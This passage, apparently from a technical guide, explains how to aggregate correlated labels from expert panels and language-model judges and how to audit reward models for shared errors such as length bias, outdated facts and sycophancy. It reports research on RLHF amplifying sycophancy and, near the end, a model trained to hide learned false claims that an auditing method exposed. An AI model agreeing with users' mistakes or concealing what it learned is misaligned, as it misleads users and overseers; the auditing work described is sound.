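If each coupling is the same for both true labels, the pairwise terms cancel when we compare yes with no using Bayes' rule. The best rule is still a weighted vote, but with different weights. For A, B and C, a correlation of 0.44 between A and B lowers the weights of A and B from 1.39 to 0.93 each. If the couplings differ between the labels, the pairwise terms remain, and agreement between two particular judges is itself evidence about the true label.

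Balasubramanian and colleagues tested both versions with six language models as judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is correct. The table shows how often each method's label was right.

| Task | Ising, couplings differ by label | Ising, same couplings | Weighted vote assuming independence | Simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
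| Relevance | 90% | 88% | 82% | 80% |
| Toxicity | 79% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| Summaries | 68% | 64% | 61% | 60% |

These are substantial gains, and the models learned from the votes without any true labels. But each task had between 1,000 and 3,000 items, and the advantage appeared only once there were enough items and judges. Human experts may also depend on one another differently from these judges. For the toxicity task, the "true" label was itself a vote of at least five human annotators, so a mistake shared by most of them would have counted as correct.

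Balasubramanian and colleagues also construct an example in which ignoring dependence reverses a confident verdict. Three judges vote no, yes and yes. Given those votes, the true probability of yes is 4%, but a method that assumes independence estimates 97%, even when it uses each judge's correct error rates. The example proves only that such a reversal is possible. That pattern of votes occurs on about one item in 400, and two of the judges vote yes on more than 90% of the items whose true label is no.

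Their theoretical results show that adding judges doesn't always make up for wrongly assuming independence. In one construction, every judge is right more often than wrong, but most of the judges say no on a fixed share of the items whose true label is yes. A method that assumes independence gets all of those items wrong, however many judges vote. The best rule gets them right because votes are lopsided, in either direction, only when the true label is yes. The trap example has no such clue, because the textbook misleads experts equally on both labels.

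### Learning from the items as well as the labels

All the methods so far use only the labels. Cao and colleagues' method, Max-MIG, also uses the scans or texts themselves. It trains two models at once. A classifier predicts the label from the scan or text alone, and an aggregator predicts it from the experts' labels alone, giving each expert a weight. Training rewards the two models for agreeing about the same item and penalises them for agreeing across different items. Without the penalty, they could score well by labelling every scan benign.

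This is how the method avoids being misled by the 100 experts who all take their labels from the same coin flip. Nothing in an image predicts how the coin will land, so an aggregator that followed those experts would agree with the classifier only by chance. The honest expert's labels are related to the images, so training gives that expert the weight.

Cao and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier and aggregator maximise this reward under two main conditions. First, some of the experts must err independently of one another, and their labels must contain all the information the panel has. Nobody needs to know who these experts are, and the others can copy them or one another. Second, once the true label is known, the experts' labels must be independent of everything else about the item.

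In one experiment, Cao and colleagues simulated ten experts labelling images from lung scans, five of whom copied two of the others. Max-MIG, using both the image and the labels, was right on 92.6% of test images. AggNet, a method that assumes independent errors, was right on 65.1%, less than the roughly 85% that would come from giving every image the more common label. Max-MIG's advantage was much smaller with real annotators. On photographs labelled by about 2.5 crowd workers each, classifiers trained with Max-MIG were right on 86.4%, compared with 85.2% for AggNet and 80.4% for majority voting.

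The second condition is the one expert panels are most likely to violate. It allows radiologists to miss the same 30% of malignant nodules, but only if those nodules look no different from the ones they catch. Shared blind spots usually involve something visible, such as small nodules near the edge of the lung. The classifier can then learn that experts call such nodules benign, and training rewards it for repeating the mistake. Cao and colleagues' experiments did not test this kind of failure, because their simulated experts made errors that depended only on the true label.

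### What three to five experts can support

Most of these models need more experts than a typical panel has. With yes-or-no labels, three experts can produce eight patterns of votes. The shares of items with each pattern add up to 100%, so only seven of them are independent, however many items the panel labels. A model with more than seven unknowns cannot have a unique solution without extra assumptions.

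| | Three experts | Four experts | Five experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers that the votes supply | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| Unknowns in Dawid-Skene | 7 | 9 | 11 |
| Unknowns in Ising, same couplings | 10 | 15 | 21 |
| Unknowns in Ising, couplings differ by label | 13 | 21 | 31 |
| Unknowns in an EBCC-style model, two subtypes per label | 15 | 19 | 23 |

With three experts, only the Dawid-Skene model passes this test, and it passes because it assumes that the experts err independently. Five experts can in principle support all four models, but a model with enough numbers can still give a wrong answer, as the Dawid-Skene model did when it fit the trap example perfectly.

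Ibrahim and colleagues note that the number of annotations the Dawid-Skene model needs grows at least in proportion to the number of experts times the square of the number of labels. With five experts choosing among ten possible doses, the model has 459 unknowns to estimate.

Drawing panels from a larger pool doesn't solve the problem either. If 30 experts label 10,000 items in random panels of three, each pair of experts labels only about 69 of the same items. That is hardly more than the 50 items in the pilot, which was too small to measure a correlation well, and these items have no known answers.

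A small panel can better estimate how often its labels are wrong by using gold items whose answers come from outcomes. The organiser groups these items by pattern of votes and counts how often each pattern gave the right label. In the trap example, three experts labelling 200 gold items would agree on about 146 and be wrong on 20 of those. The organiser would estimate that 14% of unanimous labels are wrong, with a 95% interval from 9% to 20%. This estimate doesn't require a model of how the experts' errors are related. It can't identify which labels are wrong, but the project can record that error rate instead of treating unanimous labels as nearly certain. Rare patterns need more gold items, so it makes sense to pool patterns that differ only in which of two similar experts dissented.

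For a panel of three, it is reasonable to give each source one vote and use gold items to set the confidence. With five experts and several thousand items, it is worth checking the vote against an Ising model with the same couplings for both labels. If the two methods give different labels, the organiser can compare them on the gold items.

### Asking experts to predict one another

Another way to get more from a small panel is to ask each expert to predict the others' answers as well as giving their own. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy built a voting rule on these predictions in 2017. It picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people chose than the group predicted.

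Suppose three paediatricians give an outdated dose and expect 90% of their colleagues to do the same. Two others give the corrected dose but expect 70% of colleagues to give the old one, because they know how common it is. On average, the five predict that 82% will give the old dose. Only 60% do, so the corrected dose is the surprisingly popular answer, and the rule selects it even though most of the group chose the old one. The rule works because people who know the correct answer often know the common mistake too, while people who make the mistake seldom expect disagreement.

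If all five experts learned the old figure, no one on the panel knows the current one. They might predict that 95% will give the old dose, and when 100% do, the rule selects that dose because it was more common than predicted.

The rule is also erratic with small panels, because each vote in a panel of five shifts the result by 20 percentage points. Suppose the usual dose is correct and all five experts expect 90% of colleagues to choose it. If one expert chooses another dose by mistake, the usual dose's share falls to 80%, which is less than predicted, so the rule picks the wrong dose.

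Asa Palley and Jack Soll apply a similar idea to numerical estimates. When experts share some information, a plain average gives it too much weight because each of them uses it. Their predictions of one another's estimates lean even further toward the shared information, since it's the part of the others' evidence that they can see. The simplest version of Palley and Soll's method therefore corrects for the shared information by moving the average estimate away from the average prediction, by the size of the gap between them.

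For example, five radiologists measure a tumour that is 20 millimetres wide. An AI system has told them all that it is 26, and their own readings average 20. Each gives the two sources equal weight, so their estimates average 23. Each also expects the others to have seen the AI's figure, so their predictions of the others' estimates average 24.5. The predictions are 1.5 millimetres higher than the estimates on average, and lowering the average estimate by that much gives 21.5.

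The correction also helps on average. In the earlier example with these weights, it lowers the error variance of the five radiologists' average from 0.30 to 0.175, close to the 0.17 that the best weights would achieve. This assumes that the radiologists know what the others have seen and reason correctly about how they will use it. If some of them privately consulted a chatbot and didn't expect others to have done so, their predictions would not reflect the shared source.

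These methods take more work than an ordinary vote, since each expert must also make a prediction for every item. They do not protect against the worst-case dependence discussed earlier. According to Balasubramanian and colleagues, a recent version for language models uses judges' past labels to estimate how they would predict one another's labels, but its guarantees assume that the judges are conditionally independent.

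### When to stop asking

Instead of fixing the number of opinions in advance, a project can collect them one at a time and decide after each whether to accept the label or pay for more evidence. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, designed a method for making this choice when the people or models checking a label may share a bias.

JABER starts with an existing label. It can accept the label, have someone inspect it and pass or fail it, get a fresh label, send the item to an arbitrator, or leave it unresolved. After each inspection or fresh label, it updates the joint probabilities of whether the current label is right and whether a shared bias is affecting this item. A pass could mean that the label is right, or that it is wrong and the bias favours it.

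More inspections can't always show whether inspectors pass a label because it is right or because they share a bias. Suppose a preference label favours the longer of two answers. Unbiased inspectors pass 80% of correct labels and 20% of wrong ones. A shared bias toward long answers raises the pass rate for wrong labels to 80% as well. Before any inspection, the label has a 70% chance of being right, and there is a 30% chance that the inspectors share this bias.

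If ten inspectors return eight passes and two fails, treating them as independent gives a 99.99% probability that the label is right, while JABER's calculation gives 85%. That figure would stay near 85% after a thousand inspections with the same pass rate, because a correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias produce passes equally often. The two cases differ only in their starting probabilities, which have a ratio of $0.7\times0.7$ to $0.3\times0.3$.

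A fresh label can break the tie if the bias affects it less. Suppose someone who hasn't seen the current label compares the two answers with their lengths disguised and is right 80% of the time regardless of the bias. If the new label agrees, the probability that the original is right rises from 85% to about 96%. If it disagrees, the probability falls to about 58%. (JABER would then switch to the new label, even though the original is still more likely to be right, and would probably need further evidence before accepting either.)

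The method has to track combinations of label and bias because their separate probabilities can be the same in situations that call for different actions. Yang and colleagues describe two situations in which the label has a 50% chance of being right and the bias a 50% chance of being active. In the first, the label is probably either correct without bias or wrong with it. Inspections can't distinguish these cases, so getting a fresh label is the better first step. In the second, the label is probably either wrong without bias or correct with it. These cases produce very different pass rates, so the cheaper inspection is the better choice.

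Yang and colleagues found a modest benefit when they compared JABER with a version that keeps the two probabilities separate. They scored both on a loss that adds the cost of checking to penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. In simulations where shared bias made repeated inspections unreliable, JABER's expected loss was 4.65% lower on average. Planning several steps ahead instead of one lowered the loss more, by 10.05% on average. The simulations drew their data from JABER's own model and gave JABER the correct settings, whereas a real project would have to estimate how strongly each bias affects each kind of check, probably from gold items.

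A lower loss also doesn't always mean fewer wrong labels. In one simulated setting, a wrong label added 80 times as much to the loss as an inspection, and half the initial labels were right. JABER accepted wrong labels on 4.5% of items, compared with 12.9% for the version with separate probabilities. In another setting, a wrong label added 20 times as much as an inspection, and 70% of the initial labels were right. JABER minimised the loss by accepting every label without checking, which left 30% of them wrong. An organiser who sets the penalty for errors too low will save on inspections but get a dataset with many wrong labels.

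Yang and colleagues also ran the method on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, with language models doing all the checking. JABER made no labelling errors and cost 2.67% less than the version with separate probabilities. This controlled test gives little idea of the savings on a panel of human specialists.

An organiser can apply the same reasoning without the full algorithm by working out how much each possible answer from the next expert would change the probability that the label is wrong. In the trap example, a unanimous label from five readers of the outdated textbook is wrong 17% of the time. If a sixth reader agrees, that probability rises to 18%. If the sixth expert is instead an outsider, who is right on 75% of items including the traps, agreement lowers the probability from 17% to 6% and disagreement raises it to 38%. At five minutes an item, either opinion costs about nine dollars,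 but only the outsider's can help the organiser identify which unanimous labels most need an outcome check.

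## Checking what a reward model has learned from shared errors

Some wrong labels will get past any panel and any aggregation rule, and the reward model will train on them. The harm they do depends largely on whether they share a pattern that the model can detect in the answers.

### Random and shared errors in the Bradley-Terry model

The formula that turned the paediatricians' preferences into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, named after Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published a paper on it in 1952. If experts prefer answer A to answer B 73% of the time, the log-odds of preferring A are 1.0, so a well-fitted reward model gives A a score 1.0 higher than B's.

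Suppose careful experts would prefer A with probability $p$, but slips of attention flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random. The recorded preference for A is then

$$p' = \tfrac12 + (1-2\varepsilon)\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is below one half, $p'$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. For example, flipping a fifth of the labels lowers a 90% preference for A to 74%. The reward model still scores A higher, but the score gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0.

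Now suppose the experts make no slips but all tend to mistake length for thoroughness, which adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the longer answer. On a pair where the shorter answer is better by 0.5, they choose the longer one 62% of the time, when they should choose the shorter one that often. The reward model fits these labels best by adding 1.0 to the score of every longer answer, so it treats length as quality. More labels from the same experts only make the estimate of that 1.0 more precise.

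A reward model can learn an error this way only if the error correlates with something visible, such as an outdated dose, a numbered list or a flattering first sentence. If wrong labels have nothing visible in common, they act much more like randomly flipped labels.

The problem can also arise when experts err on different items. If each independently leans toward the longer answer, the lean survives averaging even though their error correlation may be close to zero, so a pilot that finds little correlation doesn't rule it out. Taking a majority vote first makes the lean stronger. By Condorcet's arithmetic, a 60% preference for the longer of two equally good answers becomes 65% on a panel of three.

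### How training amplifies a small bias

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) give a calculation that applies to any shared bias. The paper is about the hypothesis that annotators under sustained distress may come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They have no direct evidence that this happens in preference labelling, and most of what they cite about strain comes from content moderation.

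Suppose a fifth of the labels come from affected annotators, who are 15 percentage points more likely than the others to choose a particular one of two equally good answers. The share of labels favoring that answer rises from 50% to 53%, which adds $\log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12$ to its score.

The developer then trains a language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$ for departing from the starting model. If training reaches the exact optimum, the probability of each answer $y$ is proportional to

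$$\pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\lambda}.$$

A score advantage of 0.12 therefore multiplies the odds of using the favoured feature by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. With a penalty strength $\lambda$ of 0.1, that factor is 3.3, so a model that started out using the feature half the time would end up using it about 77% of the time.

| Labels favour the feature | Use after training, $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
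|---|---|---|---|
| 51% of the time | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 53% | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |

With a penalty strength of 1, the trained model uses the feature as often as the annotators chose it. Weaker penalties exaggerate the preference, because training maximizes the score rather than matching the annotators' proportions.

These figures assume that the answers differ only in this feature and that training reaches the optimum, which it often doesn't. In one experiment described below, labels favoured a feature with log-odds of 0.95 and the penalty strength was 0.1. The formula predicts that the trained model would use the feature more than 99.9% of the time, but the model used it 96% of the time.

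How much training changes a behaviour also depends on the starting model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that the change in how often a yes-or-no behaviour occurs scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its frequency before training. The same conditions that raise one behaviour from 50% to 77% raise another from 1% to only about 3%.

### BA-DPO

One way to keep a shared bias out of the trained model is to estimate the bias separately from quality. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) does this for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. In DPO, an answer's score is $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before, plus a constant that cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt.

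The developer first names an attribute, such as being much longer than the other answer. Let $\delta$ be 1 for an answer that has the attribute and 0 for one that doesn't, and let $\theta_k$ be annotator $k$'s bias toward it. BA-DPO then models the log-odds that annotator $k$ prefers A to B as

$$r(A)-r(B)+\theta_k(\delta_A-\delta_B).$$

Training estimates the scores and biases together, and the developer keeps only the language model afterward. When a long answer beats a short one, bias explains part of the result, so the comparison changes the language model less than it would in ordinary DPO. When a short answer beats a long one, the comparison changes the model more than it would in ordinary DPO.

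The difficulty is that the labels reveal how annotators' biases differ, but not how much bias they share. Suppose three experts compare answers that differ only in length and choose the longer one 62%, 73% and 82% of the time. At least two explanations fit perfectly:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias if length is worth nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Bias if length is worth 1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

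Expert C's bias exceeds expert A's by 1.0 in both rows. But adding a constant to the value of length and subtracting it from everyone's bias doesn't change the predicted probability of any label. Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity about the biases if overlapping assignments link all the annotators through comparisons in which just one answer has the attribute. If two groups of annotators never judge the same pairs, the labels don't determine how the groups' biases compare either.

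Someone has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity. By default, BA-DPO treats the whole shared preference as bias, so the trained model should use the attribute about as often as the starting model did. A developer can instead set a target, such as signing half of all letters with a woman's name. Ferrara and colleagues describe this choice as a normative decision that can't be derived from the labels.

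The default works better for style than for facts. If the attribute were "gives the outdated dose", the goal of BA-DPO would be to keep the outdated dose as common as it was before training. The starting model may have learned that dose from the same textbooks as the experts, so correcting the labels would be better.

#### Results with simulated and real annotators

To test the method with known biases, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to 7,177 pairs of answers, using first names that signalled gender and whether the person was Black or white. Sixty simulated annotators voted on the pairs, with biases averaging about 1.0 in log-odds toward women's names and toward names associated with Black people. A further test used MultiPref, whose annotators include both crowd workers and experts. When one answer in a MultiPref pair had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer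 answer won 73% of the time.

The table compares the starting models with ordinary DPO and with the version of BA-DPO that estimates one shared bias per attribute. The small model has 0.5 billion parameters and the larger one 8 billion. A token is a word or part of a word.

| What the model produces | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | BA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman's name, small model | 50% | 96% | 55% |
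| Woman's name, larger model | 47% | 97% | 49% |
| Black-coded name, small model | 52% | 99% | 61% |
| Black-coded name, larger model | 52% | 99% | 56% |
| Average length, small model | 289 tokens | 385 | 341 |
| Average length, larger model | 310 tokens | 378 | 344 |

BA-DPO removed 81% to 95% of the shift in names and about half of the lengthening. The names test favoured BA-DPO, because the simulated annotators followed the formula it assumes. With real annotators, nobody knows how much of the lengthening was a mistake, since longer answers are sometimes better. MultiPref is the closest thing to an expert panel in this evidence, but the results don't separate its experts from its crowd workers.

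Methods designed for disagreement between annotators did much worse. One of them, Group-DRO, gives more weight to groups whose labels the model fits badly. It removed only 4% to 18% of the shift in names, because reweighting groups does little to correct a bias that most of them share.

#### The attribute must be named in advance

BA-DPO corrects only for attributes that the developer has named and a computer can detect in an answer. When Ferrara and colleagues named the gender signal but not the racial one, the small model still signed with a Black-coded name 99% of the time. The correction for gender also removed only 28% of the shift, instead of 89%. The model had concentrated its signatures on Black women's names, so the uncorrected racial bias brought back the gender bias.

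Correcting a bias toward one feature can also push training toward another. At its published strength, an older length-penalty method cut MultiPref answers to 138 tokens but raised the share containing headings, lists or other markup from 58% in the starting model to 70%. Lamparth (2026) reports in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a length penalty shortened answers as intended but made the model overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. A project that corrects a known bias therefore needs to check for new ones.

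### What researchers have measured in reward models

Unlike the names experiment, which started with a known bias, studies of existing reward models look for biases in a finished model. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they produced pairs of answers to 100 questions, with the answers in each pair differing mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models trained on the same collection of preference data scored it.

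The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, compared with about half for random guessing. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than half the time. Across the features, the average correlation with preference was −0.12 for humans and +0.36 for the models.

The training data may partly explain the disagreement. When only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen it 54.4% of the time. When only one used list formatting, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time. Preferences like these could have taught the models to treat such features as signs of quality. But different people judged the new pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two groups. For four of the five features, the judges were crowd workers, so the study can't show what specialists would have preferred.

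Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the models on extra examples in which the losing answer displayed the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with people fell to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement over flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%, because the original models already chose flattering answers less often than people did and retraining widened that gap. Correcting a bias without first measuring its direction can therefore increase disagreement with people.

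Newer models have similar faults. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, examined five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and biases caused by the order in which answers appear.

Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, is especially relevant to shared errors. Shapira and colleagues prove that when the Bradley-Terry model fits the labels exactly, the reward model favours agreement on average if and only if annotators do. Annotators favour agreement in this sense when their average log-odds of choosing an answer that endorses the user's mistake over one that corrects it are positive. A count of preferences can give the opposite result, because a few very strong preferences for correction can outweigh many slight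 preferences for agreement in the average.

Annotators might favour agreement partly because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the problem is worst when the person who writes a question also judges the answers. They didn't test this, but a project can easily avoid the risk by giving the two jobs to different people.

Researchers tested public reward models on questions with known answers. They added a user's mistaken belief to each question, then generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers received the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The corrections scored higher on the rest, so these models didn't always favour agreement. The experiment didn't measure the original annotators' preferences, so it can't show that their mistakes caused the higher scores for endorsing answers.

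A reward model's bias can come from its base model instead of its labels, because developers usually build reward models from language models that have already learned from large amounts of text. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports an experiment that trained reward models from different base models while controlling the source and quantity of preference data. Differences in values between the base models persisted in the reward models. An auditor who finds a bias should therefore check whether the panel's labels contain it before blaming the panel.

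These studies show that reward models pick up superficial features, and in the BA-DPO experiments, training amplified biases in the labels. It is reasonable to expect the same of a factual error from a panel of specialists, such as an outdated dose. But none of the studies traces such an error into a reward model, and nobody has measured how strong the effect would be.

### Why the panel's own labels can't clear a model

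Developers usually test a reward model on some of the panel's labels that they held back from training. This detects a model that has learned the panel's preferences badly, but a model scores higher if it has also learned the panel's mistakes.

Suppose there are two reward models in the trap example, where an outdated textbook misleads all five experts on one item in ten. One model repeats the textbook's error on those items and is right on the rest, while the other is always right.

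| Reward model | Agreement with the panel's held-out labels | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the textbook's error | 98.9% | 90% |
| Always right | 89.0% | 100% |

A developer who relied on the held-out labels would choose the faulty model, which scores ten points higher on them. Holding out more labels would make that mistake more likely, because labels alone can't reveal an error that every expert shares.

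Held-out labels can still help show which features a model relies on. Ferrara and colleagues compared how well a trained model predicted labels on pairs that differed in length and on pairs that didn't. After ordinary DPO, the small model was 13 percentage points more accurate on the pairs that differed, which suggests that it was using length to predict the annotators' choices. After BA-DPO, the difference was at most 2 points. A large gap identifies a feature worth testing, though it doesn't show that the annotators were wrong to prefer length.

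Checking whether several reward models agree has the same weakness. Five models trained on the trap panel's labels can all learn to score the outdated dose higher, and their agreement would be no more informative than the experts' was. Disagreement between the models is more useful because it points to answers for which the labels were sparse or inconsistent. If the reward models come from different base models, a bias found in only one of them probably comes from its base model.

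### Paired answers that differ in one feature

The first check to run is the one Bharadwaj and colleagues used, because testing for a factual error this way needs no new expert labels. The auditor chooses possible errors to test from the inventory of what the experts share. For example, if the panel may have learned an outdated dose, the auditor writes 100 answers about children's medicines, copies each one with only the dose changed, and has the reward model score both versions.

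Features of style take more care to test, because rewriting an answer to make it longer may also change its tone. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite an answer to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions, so any side effects of rewriting should appear in both. Someone also has to judge which version is better, since a longer answer may deserve its higher score.

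A reward model with no preference would usually score the altered version higher in 40 to 60 of 100 pairs. The size of the score gap matters as much as the count, which would be 100 whether a model always adds 0.12 for the outdated dose or always adds 3. Dividing the average gap by the penalty strength roughly forecasts how much training will raise the log-odds of the outdated dose.

This check can find only what someone thought to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes a method that could suggest more to test. It generates possible explanations for a reward model's scores and filters them by testing altered answers. From 50 scored pairs, the method produced six candidate explanations, including redundant elaboration and polished language. An auditor could test such candidates alongside the inventory, though a list drawn from 50 pairs will probably miss errors confined to a narrow topic.

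### Test items with known outcomes

Paired answers show which features the reward model scores higher, but not how often it scores wrong answers above correct ones. To measure that, the auditor needs test questions whose correct answers are known from outcomes. Shapira and colleagues use a helpful design that compares the average scores of several correct and several incorrect answers to each question, so the result depends less on the wording of any one answer.

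Some items should test for the suspected error, and others should come at random from the normal mix. Twenty questions about children's doses will quickly show whether the reward model has learned the outdated figure. In the trap example, a random sample of 50 items would contain about five traps, and almost certainly at least one, even if nobody had suspected the textbook.

Public benchmark scores are a poor way to check whether a reward model has learned shared errors. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a search for superficial clues to the preferred answers in RewardBench 2, a widely used test of reward models. In one part of the benchmark, nine of the ten strongest clues involved length or formatting, and in the mathematics part, a teacher-like opening predicted the preferred answer. A reward model with the right superficial habits could therefore score well. Bharadwaj and colleagues' retraining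 considerably changed their models' biases but barely changed the average score on the original RewardBench.

### Labels from an outside group

Many preferences can't be checked against an outcome. For these, the project can ask people who don't share the suspected cause of the errors to label a sample of the same pairs.

Suppose the panel chooses the longer answer in 73% of 200 comparisons and the outsiders choose it in 55% of another 200. The log-odds are 1.0 and 0.2, so the panel's preference for length is stronger by 0.8, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 1.2 if every comparison is treated as independent. With only a few people in each group, the true uncertainty is larger.

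This comparison measures the difference between the groups' biases. That difference equals the panel's whole bias only if the outsiders have none, which the labels cannot confirm. Ferrara and colleagues suggest that a small set of judgments from annotators known to be unbiased could resolve the ambiguity in BA-DPO, but they leave the idea to future work.

Using language models as the outsiders is risky. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, three now-superseded commercial models chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

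A small set of outside labels can also help correct a large set from the panel. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method that uses a few human labels to correct many labels made by a language model. The method gives the human labels more weight when the model's bias is large compared with the noise in the small human sample. Suppose a project has 100 outside labels, a very large number of panel labels, and no correlation between the two groups' choices on the same pair. To estimate how often the longer answer should win, its formula gives the outside labels 80% of the weight if the panel is off by ten percentage points, but only 14% if it is off by two. Frankel and colleagues did not study expert panels, and a project would have to estimate its panel's bias from the same 100 outside labels.

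### What training amplifies

The last step is to check the answers the trained model produces, because we can't tell from the labels alone which biases will grow. On MultiPref, annotators favoured long answers and answers with markup about equally, each with odds of 2.7 to 1. Ordinary DPO made the small model's answers a third longer, but raised its use of markup by less than the variation between training runs.

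One test takes little compute and no training. The auditor has the starting model write $N$ answers to each prompt, keeps the one the reward model scores highest, and counts how often the kept answers have the suspect feature. If one answer in ten has the feature and the reward model always prefers answers with it, the best of 16 answers will have it $1-0.9^{16} = 81\%$ of the time. If the feature doesn't affect the score, the figure stays at 10%.

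Shapira and colleagues used this test to check their predictions about sycophancy. As $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward model gave endorsing answers the higher average score and fell on the other prompts. The test also covers a case that average scores can miss, in which a few flawed answers score extremely high and become common only when selection is strong.

The auditor should then repeat the earlier checks on answers from the fully trained model. Lamparth proves that a successful correction, a shift to a different bias and an overcorrection can all produce identical results on a fixed set of test answers, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. The three outcomes differ in the answers the language model goes on to write, which may be unlike any in the test set.

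Reading a sample of answers from before and after training is the simplest way to notice a change that nobody predicted. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two models more systematically by looking for words that training made more probable. In one test, the method was applied to a model that had learned 52 false claims about reward models and had then been trained to hide them. It revealed several of the claims and their common theme. If the word list for a medical model included an old dose or the name of a withdrawn drug, the project team would know which labels to recheck.
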